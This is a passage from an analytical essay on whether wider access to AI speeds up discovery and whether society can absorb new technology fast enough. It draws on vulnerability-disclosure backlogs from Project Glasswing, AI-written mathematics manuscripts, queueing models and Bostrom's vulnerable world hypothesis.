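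More effort is wasted in crowded fields. Ten teams would cover between nine and ten of the 100 problems on average, so they would duplicate little work. A thousand teams would cover virtually all of them, but would use ten times the effort of 100 teams to get about 1.6 times the coverage. A single value of λ doesn't capture this difference. New entrants add most in fields with many more good problems than people working on them.

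Duplication is also less wasteful when success is uncertain. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working, the director's 100 teams solve 30 problems on average. The uncoordinated teams solve 26, because a second attempt on a problem often succeeds where the first failed. So the director's advantage shrinks from more than a third to about an eighth.

However, the example assumes that teams choose independently, which they may not do if they all ask the same AI model what to work on. If the model steers every team towards the same 20 problems, 100 teams cover 20 at most, and adding more teams doesn't help. There is already some evidence of narrowing in science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those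 who did not, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so the threefold difference may overstate the effect of AI. Much of the study period also came before chatbots. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more scientists with AI will explore more topics. A single company running ten thousand copies of one model would presumably have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

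Secrecy can slow discovery under either arrangement. Researchers can build only on knowledge they have, so ten thousand groups that publish nothing each work from a smaller A than the formula assumes. Five secretive companies impose a similar loss on everyone outside them. Communities that share their results can make fast progress on small budgets. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete in public to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, they had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, or a little over 4% per step. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

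The speedrun works because anyone can rent the machines to test an idea, but some discoveries appear only at a scale that few can afford. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improve 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A group with a small budget can't check whether its idea is one that works only in a huge training run. The same holds for any experiment with a large minimum cost, such as a clinical trial. In these cases, dividing a fixed budget among more groups produces fewer discoveries, because no group can pay for the decisive test.

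### Whether one actor's restraint delays a discovery

How much the number of actors matters also depends on what happens if one of them holds back. History offers some evidence, because people have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together, so no single inventor is indispensable.

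Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He said many discoveries with one known discoverer only look like exceptions, because other scientists were often close behind and dropped the work when they saw the result in print. Of the 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber studied, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

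These numbers look a lot like what we would see if researchers picked problems at random. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples have two people reaching for them, 61 have three and 15 have four. This is the example of the 100 teams on a larger scale, and about 37% of the apples go unpicked. So even the data that made discoveries look inevitable are compatible with researchers overlooking many ideas that were ready to be found.

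There are other reasons not to conclude that restraint is pointless. Lists of multiple discoveries leave out discoveries that nobody made, and the ones they include can be decades apart. Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists ignored them until three botanists reached similar results around 1900. This counts as a multiple discovery, even though the world went without the knowledge for more than thirty years.

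In a simple model, one actor's restraint delays a discovery less when more actors are pursuing it. Suppose each of several equally good groups would need ten years on average to make a discovery alone, with the same chance of success on any day. The average wait until one succeeds is ten years divided by the number of groups. If one of two groups stops, the wait doubles from five years to ten. If one of ten stops, it rises from 12 months to a little over 13, and if one of 100 stops, it rises by about nine hours.

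In practice, some groups are more capable than others, and a leader that declines to pursue a discovery delays it by roughly the length of its lead. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about three to ten months, so a leading company's restraint delays a discovery by some months if the work takes only one good model and a modest budget. The delay may be longer if others don't notice the restraint and don't know the discovery is possible. It is also longer when the work takes thousands of chips or a special laboratory, because few others can do it.

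Going from ten capable groups to a hundred removes almost any chance that a discovery will be delayed because one group decided against pursuing it. This gives some support to the premise that more actors means faster discovery. But the average discovery may not come much sooner if all the groups are waiting on the same experiments.

### The view that a few laboratories set the pace

Some people think the focus on outsiders is misplaced because the most important acceleration will happen inside the companies that build frontier models. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems working on better AI. Outsiders would get the results months later, if at all.

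AI is doing more of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that wrote short snippets of code gave way to agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models did the rating. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

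Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, and they say little about how much faster research goes. Cunningham and colleagues try to connect the two. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up on its own, with no growth in human staff or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the following product to be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability)

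The first factor is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The third factor is about 6.5 on a scale tied to Epoch AI's capabilities index, and comes from Epoch's work on how capabilities rise with compute. The second factor must therefore be at least 1 divided by 6.5, which means each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

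Cunningham and colleagues use AI engineers' reports of their own productivity to estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so each round of improvement leads to a smaller one and the process fades unless people keep adding staff and chips. The estimate is very rough because it relies on self-reports, which put productivity at 1.4 to 2 times normal in METR's survey of technical workers and about 4 times normal in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

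Even if more actors with powerful AI did speed up discovery, the acceleration might not last. If training a model consisted of two steps that cost the same, and AI could improve only one of them, making that step free would halve the total cost, so efficiency could at most double. Further gains would have to come from the other step. AI agents may also be taking the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but reaches only the low branches. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 of compute each to improve an already optimised record, and The Decoder reported that their contributions were small. The newest models in late 2026 are better than those six, so the result is quickly becoming outdated.

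Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could get rapidly better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. Algorithms, code and mathematics are easy to check, which makes them easy to train on. For example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Results in medicine, farming and manufacturing are harder to check, so an AI laboratory could speed up its own research tenfold and still have no way of knowing whether a new alloy cracks in the cold.

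On balance, the view that a few leading laboratories will drive progress is convincing for AI research itself, given their advantages in compute, secrecy and early use of their own models. Wide access adds little to that research beyond open communities' work on small models. But the leading laboratories won't necessarily set the pace of technology in general, because most technology has to work outside a data centre.

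### Where research has to wait

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", expect conditions outside the data centre to determine the pace of technological change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between a rise in AI capability and any effect on society. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

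Narayanan's slides for the World Bank describe separate limits on how fast a new method can become a product, how fast people can start using it, and how fast organisations can change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the production floor around them. The number of users can also overstate how far adoption has progressed. The slides give an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

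Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back invention. AI developers have already trained on most of what the internet offers, so further progress in many fields depends on AI systems learning from real use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because engineers needed experience from the road to make the cars safe, but could put only a few on the road until they were safe, and more thinking does not shorten such a loop by much.

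If he is right, wide access could matter more than total research effort, since more users in more places produce more experience to learn from. But what the users learn would have to reach someone who can improve the model. A company that runs its model as a service can collect this feedback, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with their copies.

Software is the best place to look for a speed-up, because it needs no laboratory and AI is good at writing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought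 it to 180%.

Developers who wrote almost three times as much code started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps and no rise in total app use. They attribute this pattern to weak links in the process, since a release also requires deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. As long as people do this work, it limits how much the extra code can add.

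Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how well one can replace the other. A value of 1 means that more of one can always make up for less of the other, though at a worsening rate. A value near 0 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to the second case.

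The century-in-a-decade argument depends heavily on how easily thinking can substitute for physical inputs to research. When MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for laboratories, equipment and physical labour, they assume that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and these inputs is exactly 1, and that thinking accounts for 70% of research effort. On those assumptions, the thinking needed for a tenfold speed-up rises from 21.5 times today's amount to about 80 times, which AI could easily supply. But if the elasticity were 0.25 and the amount of equipment stayed fixed, even unlimited thinking would raise total research effort by only about half. Nobody has measured this elasticity for science as a whole, and the figure for programmers may not apply to other research. AI that could also do the reviewing and deciding would remove the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found.

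MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace is an average, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine stood still. They add that researchers with almost unlimited thinking could design far better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. They also argue that if equipment became the bottleneck, people would have strong reasons to build more of it, and eventually to have robots run it.

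The reply about better experiments is strong. Most experiments fail or teach little, so choosing them well could help a lot. AlphaFold shows how much computation can do with enough existing data. It predicted more than 200 million protein structures that biologists would otherwise have had to work out slowly in the laboratory. The reply about averages is weaker. A hundred years of mathematics in ten wouldn't bring a hundred years of new drugs, engines and weapons, and people who worry about the pace of change mostly worry about things like these. Building more equipment also takes time. Progress in the first years after parity would probably be very uneven, with some fields advancing quickly and others limited by the speed of cell cultures and clinical trials.

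The bottlenecks also affect whether discovery is faster with few actors or many. When AI makes thinking abundant, instruments, patients, test fields, production lines and people who know how to use them are still scarce, and AI companies have few of these. A company with ten thousand copies of a powerful model can propose ten thousand new catalysts, but chemists all over the world have the equipment to test them. Discovery outside software should therefore go faster if those chemists have good AI than if only the company does.

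Most actors don't need a copy that nobody can switch off, because they can buy access to a closed model, which is usually better than an open-weight one. So the evidence that more actors means faster discovery is much stronger for adoption than for the spread of independent copies. Independent copies make the most difference to research that providers won't help with or that a government has cut off. That research includes both valuable work that cautious rules block and work that providers were right to refuse.

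## When new technology arrives faster than society can absorb it

The argument's next premise is that if wider access to AI brings more discoveries, people can't absorb them fast enough. Absorption consists of several tasks that different people do at different speeds.

Suppose a new program can copy anybody's voice from a few seconds of recording. Somebody has to notice that criminals are using it to phone parents in their children's voices. Researchers have to find out how much recording the program needs and which of the detectors on sale work. Legislators have to decide whether the bank or the customer bears the loss. Banks have to build a defence, such as calling customers back on a known number, and millions of people have to stop trusting a familiar voice on the phone. A laboratory might test a detector in a week, while a court case about who pays could take three years. Society keeps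 up with invention as long as the number of technologies that still need this kind of work doesn't keep growing.

### Cultural lag, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that the parts of a culture depend on each other but change at different rates, so a rapid change in one part requires adjustments elsewhere, which often come late. Usually tools and factories change first, and the laws and customs that govern their use follow. Ogburn's detailed example was industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories in the decades after 1870, but most states passed laws to compensate injured workers only after 1910, a lag of about forty years. Because cultural lag is the delay in an adjustment rather than the rate at which a society absorbs change, a society with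 long lags can still keep up if it works on many adjustments at once.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the harmful effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that controlling it is expensive and slow. Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma, and preferred technologies that people can correct later at low cost. The dilemma would exist even if only one new technology appeared in a century, but it gets worse if people come to depend on new technologies sooner. It is especially severe for open-weight models, because nobody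 can recall the copies after release.

The pacing problem is that law falls behind technology. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, set it out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with two colleagues. He argues that this happens because legislators write many laws as if technology won't change, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update these laws are getting slower. For instance, an American law from 1986 let the authorities obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, when hardly anyone left mail on a server that long. Making rules is only one part of absorbing a technology. Software companies fix most security flaws without any new law, and people need more than legislation to learn to distrust a voice on the phone.

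### The last century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a much faster pace of change by imagining that the events of 1925 to 2025 took place in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

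This would make no difference if Kennedy and his advisers also thought and talked ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, over the same hundred years, but people have a tenth of the time to think about it.

The second version is better. The real crisis lasted 13 days because of how fast ships sailed, how long analysts took to study photographs and how long each side took to reply. Faster invention would not necessarily have shortened these delays. It would have given each president ten times as many new weapons to understand during a term, which is a different problem from having 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. Some inventions do shorten crises, as missiles did when they replaced bombers.

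Both versions also assume the conclusion that people fall behind, because they hold human thinking at its present speed and add no people or tools to help. Other work on AI risk starts from the same point. Bales, for example, assumes without argument that harm will result from people's failure to adapt to faster change. So the claim that people will fall behind needs support from elsewhere.

### A queue of unsettled technologies

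Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country's institutions can fully absorb one major new technology a year. If a new one arrives every five years, none has to wait. If two arrive every year, then after a decade twenty have arrived and only ten have been absorbed. A technology that arrives at that point has to wait ten years for its turn.

If technologies arrive at random and some take longer to settle than others, a backlog forms well before arrivals exceed society's capacity to absorb them. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, if *a* technologies arrive per year on average and society can absorb one a year, the long-run average number of unsettled technologies is *a* / (1 − *a*), and each takes 1 / (1 − *a*) years to settle on average.

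| Arrivals per decade | Average number unsettled | Average years until settled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 |

If nine new technologies arrive each decade instead of eight, the delay doubles, even though the institutions still have some spare time. A modest increase in the pace of invention could therefore take a society from coping fairly well to coping badly.

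The key assumption is that capacity stays at one technology a year, however many arrive. If institutions could settle two a year, the first example would end with no unsettled technologies instead of ten. History gives some reason to think capacity can grow. Most rich countries have separate regulators for aviation, medicines and nuclear power that work at the same time, so there isn't a single queue. Institutions can also deal with the most dangerous technologies first. But it takes years to set up a regulator and train its staff, and people can only put the most dangerous technologies first if they recognise them early, which Collingridge thought they usually can't.

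### What adapting to a technology involves

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Limits on access act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its consequences.

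One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends somebody a personalised email to trick them into giving away access to a computer system. The criminal uses an AI model to write these emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into its files, and sells the designs to a foreign state that copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses. The company can make this harder by hiding its employees' names and contact details, and governments can deter it by threatening punishment. If the emails arrive anyway, training and warning software reduce the chance that they work, and the company can let only a few employees open the most sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful. Governments can also make it less attractive for the company's employees to work for the foreign state, since building a weapon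 usually takes know-how that isn't written down.

Bernardi and colleagues say that society has to repeat a cycle of three steps: identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, then put some of them into practice and measure whether they work. They call the capacity to do this resilience. For the arms manufacturer, one cycle might mean learning about the new emails from other firms' incident reports, choosing between staff training and stricter access rules, and then counting how many employees fall for a test message. If this takes a year and criminals change their methods every four months, the company will always be measuring its defence against an attack that criminals have stopped using.

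The cycle can also stall. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues name lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination as causes of such delays. They expect AI to be harder to deal with than smoking or climate change because it often contributes to harm indirectly. The arms manufacturer, for example, may never find out that an AI model wrote the email.

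We now know what absorption requires, but not whether anyone can do it in time. To find out, we need cases in which someone has counted both the new technologies that arrived and the work done to absorb them.

### Flaws found faster than people fix them

The best figures come from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model with strong hacking skills, so they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

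Anthropic also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. These are programs whose code anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain many of them. When a model flags a possible flaw, an outside security firm normally tries to reproduce it and assesses how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the maintainers receive a report and write a fix, or patch, which users then have to install. Anthropic (2026) tracks these stages on a public dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's counts from 2 November with those from 22 May. The May counts come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

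| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these roughly five months, the number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532. The backlog of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the patched share doubled from about 6% to 12%. At the average pace of patching in this period, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog. Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November count (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the actual number of new reports was somewhat higher.

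A second backlog forms earlier, when people check the suspected flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 by November, and Anthropic calls this review the step that limits the whole process. It can't simply skip the review, because unchecked reports are much less reliable. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, confirmed a much smaller share. He received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, covers the 34 that were public in early November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The maintainer had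 rejected 19 of these as not security flaws, confirmed six as real but minor, and not yet assessed the other nine.

False alarms take time from the people who write the patches. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) estimates that a single report can take hours to days to evaluate. At one day each, the 45 reports would take a volunteer nine working weeks. Anthropic's reports also add to many others. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that curl's security reports doubled within a year, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes how low-quality reports from AI agents burden popular projects. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

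Critics doubt Anthropic's interpretation of the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the small number of patches strange and objects that the company doesn't release enough detail for others to check its claims. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes in the programme's public record of findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. It also tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two.

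That last figure is a good reason not to treat every unpatched flaw as an emergency. Many are minor or hard to reach. But attackers can only exploit flaws they know about, and most of the backlog is still secret. That protects users only until somebody else's model finds the same flaws. Based on the lags measured so far, open-weight models take at least four to seven months to match a given level of hacking skill, and by November the programme had been running for seven months. The backlog is therefore more worrying than two attacks suggest, although nobody can say by how much.

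Companies that fix their own code have done far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses one of Anthropic's generally available models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who does the work. A company can assign paid engineers to its own product, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer who learns about the flaw through a formal reporting process. Open-source repairs are therefore slow partly because too few people are paid to make them, and more funding could help. The software industry usually keeps a flaw secret for 90 days to allow time for a patch, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for serious flaws from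 January 2027.

### Proofs that few people can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI added to the backlog of unchecked mathematics by releasing 722 AI-written manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had already published an AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture in May and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. An unreleased model produced the October manuscripts after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

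Experts usually need months or years to check a major result. If one expert could check each of the 372 groups in a month, all of them would take 31 years of work, or about four months for a hundred mathematicians who did nothing else. The field has more than a hundred mathematicians, but only a handful may understand any one of the problems, and they have their own research to do.

Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal check, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain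 errors, possibly serious ones.

In mathematics, computers can do part of the checking, and this can be as fast as discovery. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. The company says its model took 88 hours to find the solution and only 17 more to put it into formal language and verify it.

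A verified proof establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether it is the statement they cared about and understand why it is true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Other researchers can't easily build on a result they don't understand.

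An unread proof in pure mathematics harms almost nobody. It mostly wastes knowledge and time, though some papers may rely on a false result. The manuscripts are therefore good evidence that AI can produce work faster than people take it in, but weak evidence that this is dangerous.

How dangerous a backlog is depends largely on whether the checking comes before or after people are exposed. When programmers review a colleague's code before its release, a slow review delays the product, which is probably partly why Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller rise in releases than in code. A drug regulator with too many applications makes patients wait for new drugs, but doesn't expose them to unchecked ones. In these cases slow absorption limits the pace of change, so unchecked technologies don't build up in use. But when software that hospitals already run has a flaw, the hospitals are exposed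 while they wait for a fix. People are also exposed while they wait for checks on a model whose weights anyone can download. The concern that society can't keep up therefore applies most to technologies that can reach people without having to be checked first.

### Whether slow adoption gives society time

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology suggests an objection. If firms, hospitals and governments take years to adopt an invention, then society adopts even a hundred laboratory inventions at its own speed, and has time to write rules and fix problems along the way.

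This argument is convincing for harms that need wide adoption. A program that replaces accountants can't put many of them out of work until thousands of firms have bought it and reorganised their offices. A badly designed medical assistant does limited damage while only three clinics use it. The first few users also provide evidence about the harms, so slow adoption makes the Collingridge dilemma easier to handle.

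This argument is much less convincing for deliberate attacks, because they need only a few quick adopters, while defence often depends on many slow ones. Suppose 10,000 organisations run the same flawed program, and 95% of them install the patch within a month. That would be an excellent result, but it would still leave 500 organisations open to a single criminal group that adopted a new hacking tool on the day it came out. The typical organisation's speed hardly matters, because the criminals can look for the slowest ones.

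Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the danger, since anyone can study the change to learn what the flaw was. Epoch AI's finding that attacks can be built cheaply from Firefox fixes makes this a practical concern. Releasing patches faster only helps if users also install them faster. The 629 patches counted on Anthropic's dashboard are fixes that maintainers have released, and users may not have installed all of them.

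The argument about attackers also has limits. Sometimes a few actors can defend everyone, as when a browser maker automatically updates its software on hundreds of millions of computers. An attacker who adopts a tool early may lack the skill to do much with it. And attackers have exploited so few of the flaws VulnCheck tracked that there is still little evidence for a wave of attacks.

### Whether AI speeds up absorption as well

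The remaining objection is that the illustrative queue assumes a fixed capacity. If AI makes inventors faster, it may also speed up the people who check inventions, write rules and build defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers could help a great deal with decisions, but they don't expect decisions to keep pace in every case.

AI has helped more with some of these tasks than others. It clearly helps people notice problems, which is what Glasswing's models do. It helps with verification where a computer can give a definite answer, as with a Lean proof or a test that makes a program crash. There is also decent evidence that it helps build defences, at least when a company owns the code. Claude Security's customers got proposed fixes from the same kind of model that found the flaws, and had engineers who could approve them.

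Verification gets harder where no such test exists. The mathematician in *Information Age* asked ChatGPT about the new manuscripts, and it called at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. An expert still has to find out whether the paper or the chatbot is wrong. A model that checks another model's work may also share its blind spots.

No figures comparable to those for software and mathematics exist for making rules and changing habits. AI can summarise evidence and draft a bill in minutes, but drafting is a small part of the time it takes to pass a law. Legislators have to hear from the people it affects, bargain with each other and vote, and citizens may reasonably refuse to let them hurry. Some of the delay is deliberate, to prevent rash decisions. Habits also take time to change. Employees who must handle email differently still need to hear about the danger and practise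 the new routine, however quickly someone writes the training course.

Technology is arriving faster than society can absorb it in open-source software, where for months people have reported flaws faster than maintainers have fixed them. The same is plausible for other technologies that reach many people before anyone checks them, especially if their safety depends on new laws or on millions of people changing what they do. It is not established for society as a whole, because nobody has measured the rate of absorption across fields, and some of the worst delays come from a lack of paid staff. Governments and companies could hire more reviewers and maintainers fairly quickly, but even a well-funded legislature can't easily decide ten times as many questions a year.

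## How the number of capable actors changes the risk of a dangerous discovery

While a society is still learning to handle a new technology, its members are exposed to whatever others do with it. The argument's fourth premise starts from the claim that grave harm becomes more likely as more actors hold a dangerous capability. With more actors, there is a greater chance that at least one wants to cause a disaster (malice), takes a harmful step believing it will do good (misjudgement), or makes a serious mistake (accident).

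### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far through luck, not careful policy.

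Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, some metal and a battery.

In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard would have wanted to keep his idea secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed every physics department, but the students it threw out would have wondered why until some of them worked it out. It also couldn't have removed all the glass and metal. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

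Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means, at a minimum, the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

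The semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly how the world is now, has three parts. States can't watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people have a wide range of motives. Most care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

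He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Which dangers depend on the number of actors

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and the number of capable actors matters much more for some than for others.

| Type | Example | Cause of the devastation | Importance of the number of capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
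| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people with extreme motives can easily cause mass destruction | High |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack first | Low, since two are enough |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons | High, since the damage adds up |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger, and sensible people decide to use it | Low, since one is enough |

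Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, because hundreds of teams would have to succeed before civilisation collapsed. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one success would be enough to cause that collapse.

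In the "safe first strike" example, nuclear weapons are as hard to make as they really are, but neither superpower can hide its submarines or protect its missiles. Whichever side attacks first survives and destroys the other, so mutual fear could push either into war. In the "worse global warming" example, the emissions people produce by driving and heating their homes warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

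Bostrom gives the example of a physics experiment that creates strangelets, hypothetical particles that could turn the whole planet into strange matter. He considers this extremely unlikely, but scientists do make mistakes about new conditions. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, they calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. If they had made their mistake in the 1945 calculation instead, a single project could have ended life on Earth.

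Limiting the spread of AI therefore helps mainly against Type-1 vulnerabilities. It does nothing about an arms race between the two or three powers that keep the technology.

Capable actors are also harder to count than one might expect. Only one country controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, but during the attempted coup of August 1991, the coup's leaders held all three of its nuclear briefcases. Similarly, five AI companies are more than five actors if thousands of employees can use their most dangerous models.

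### How far to trust the urn

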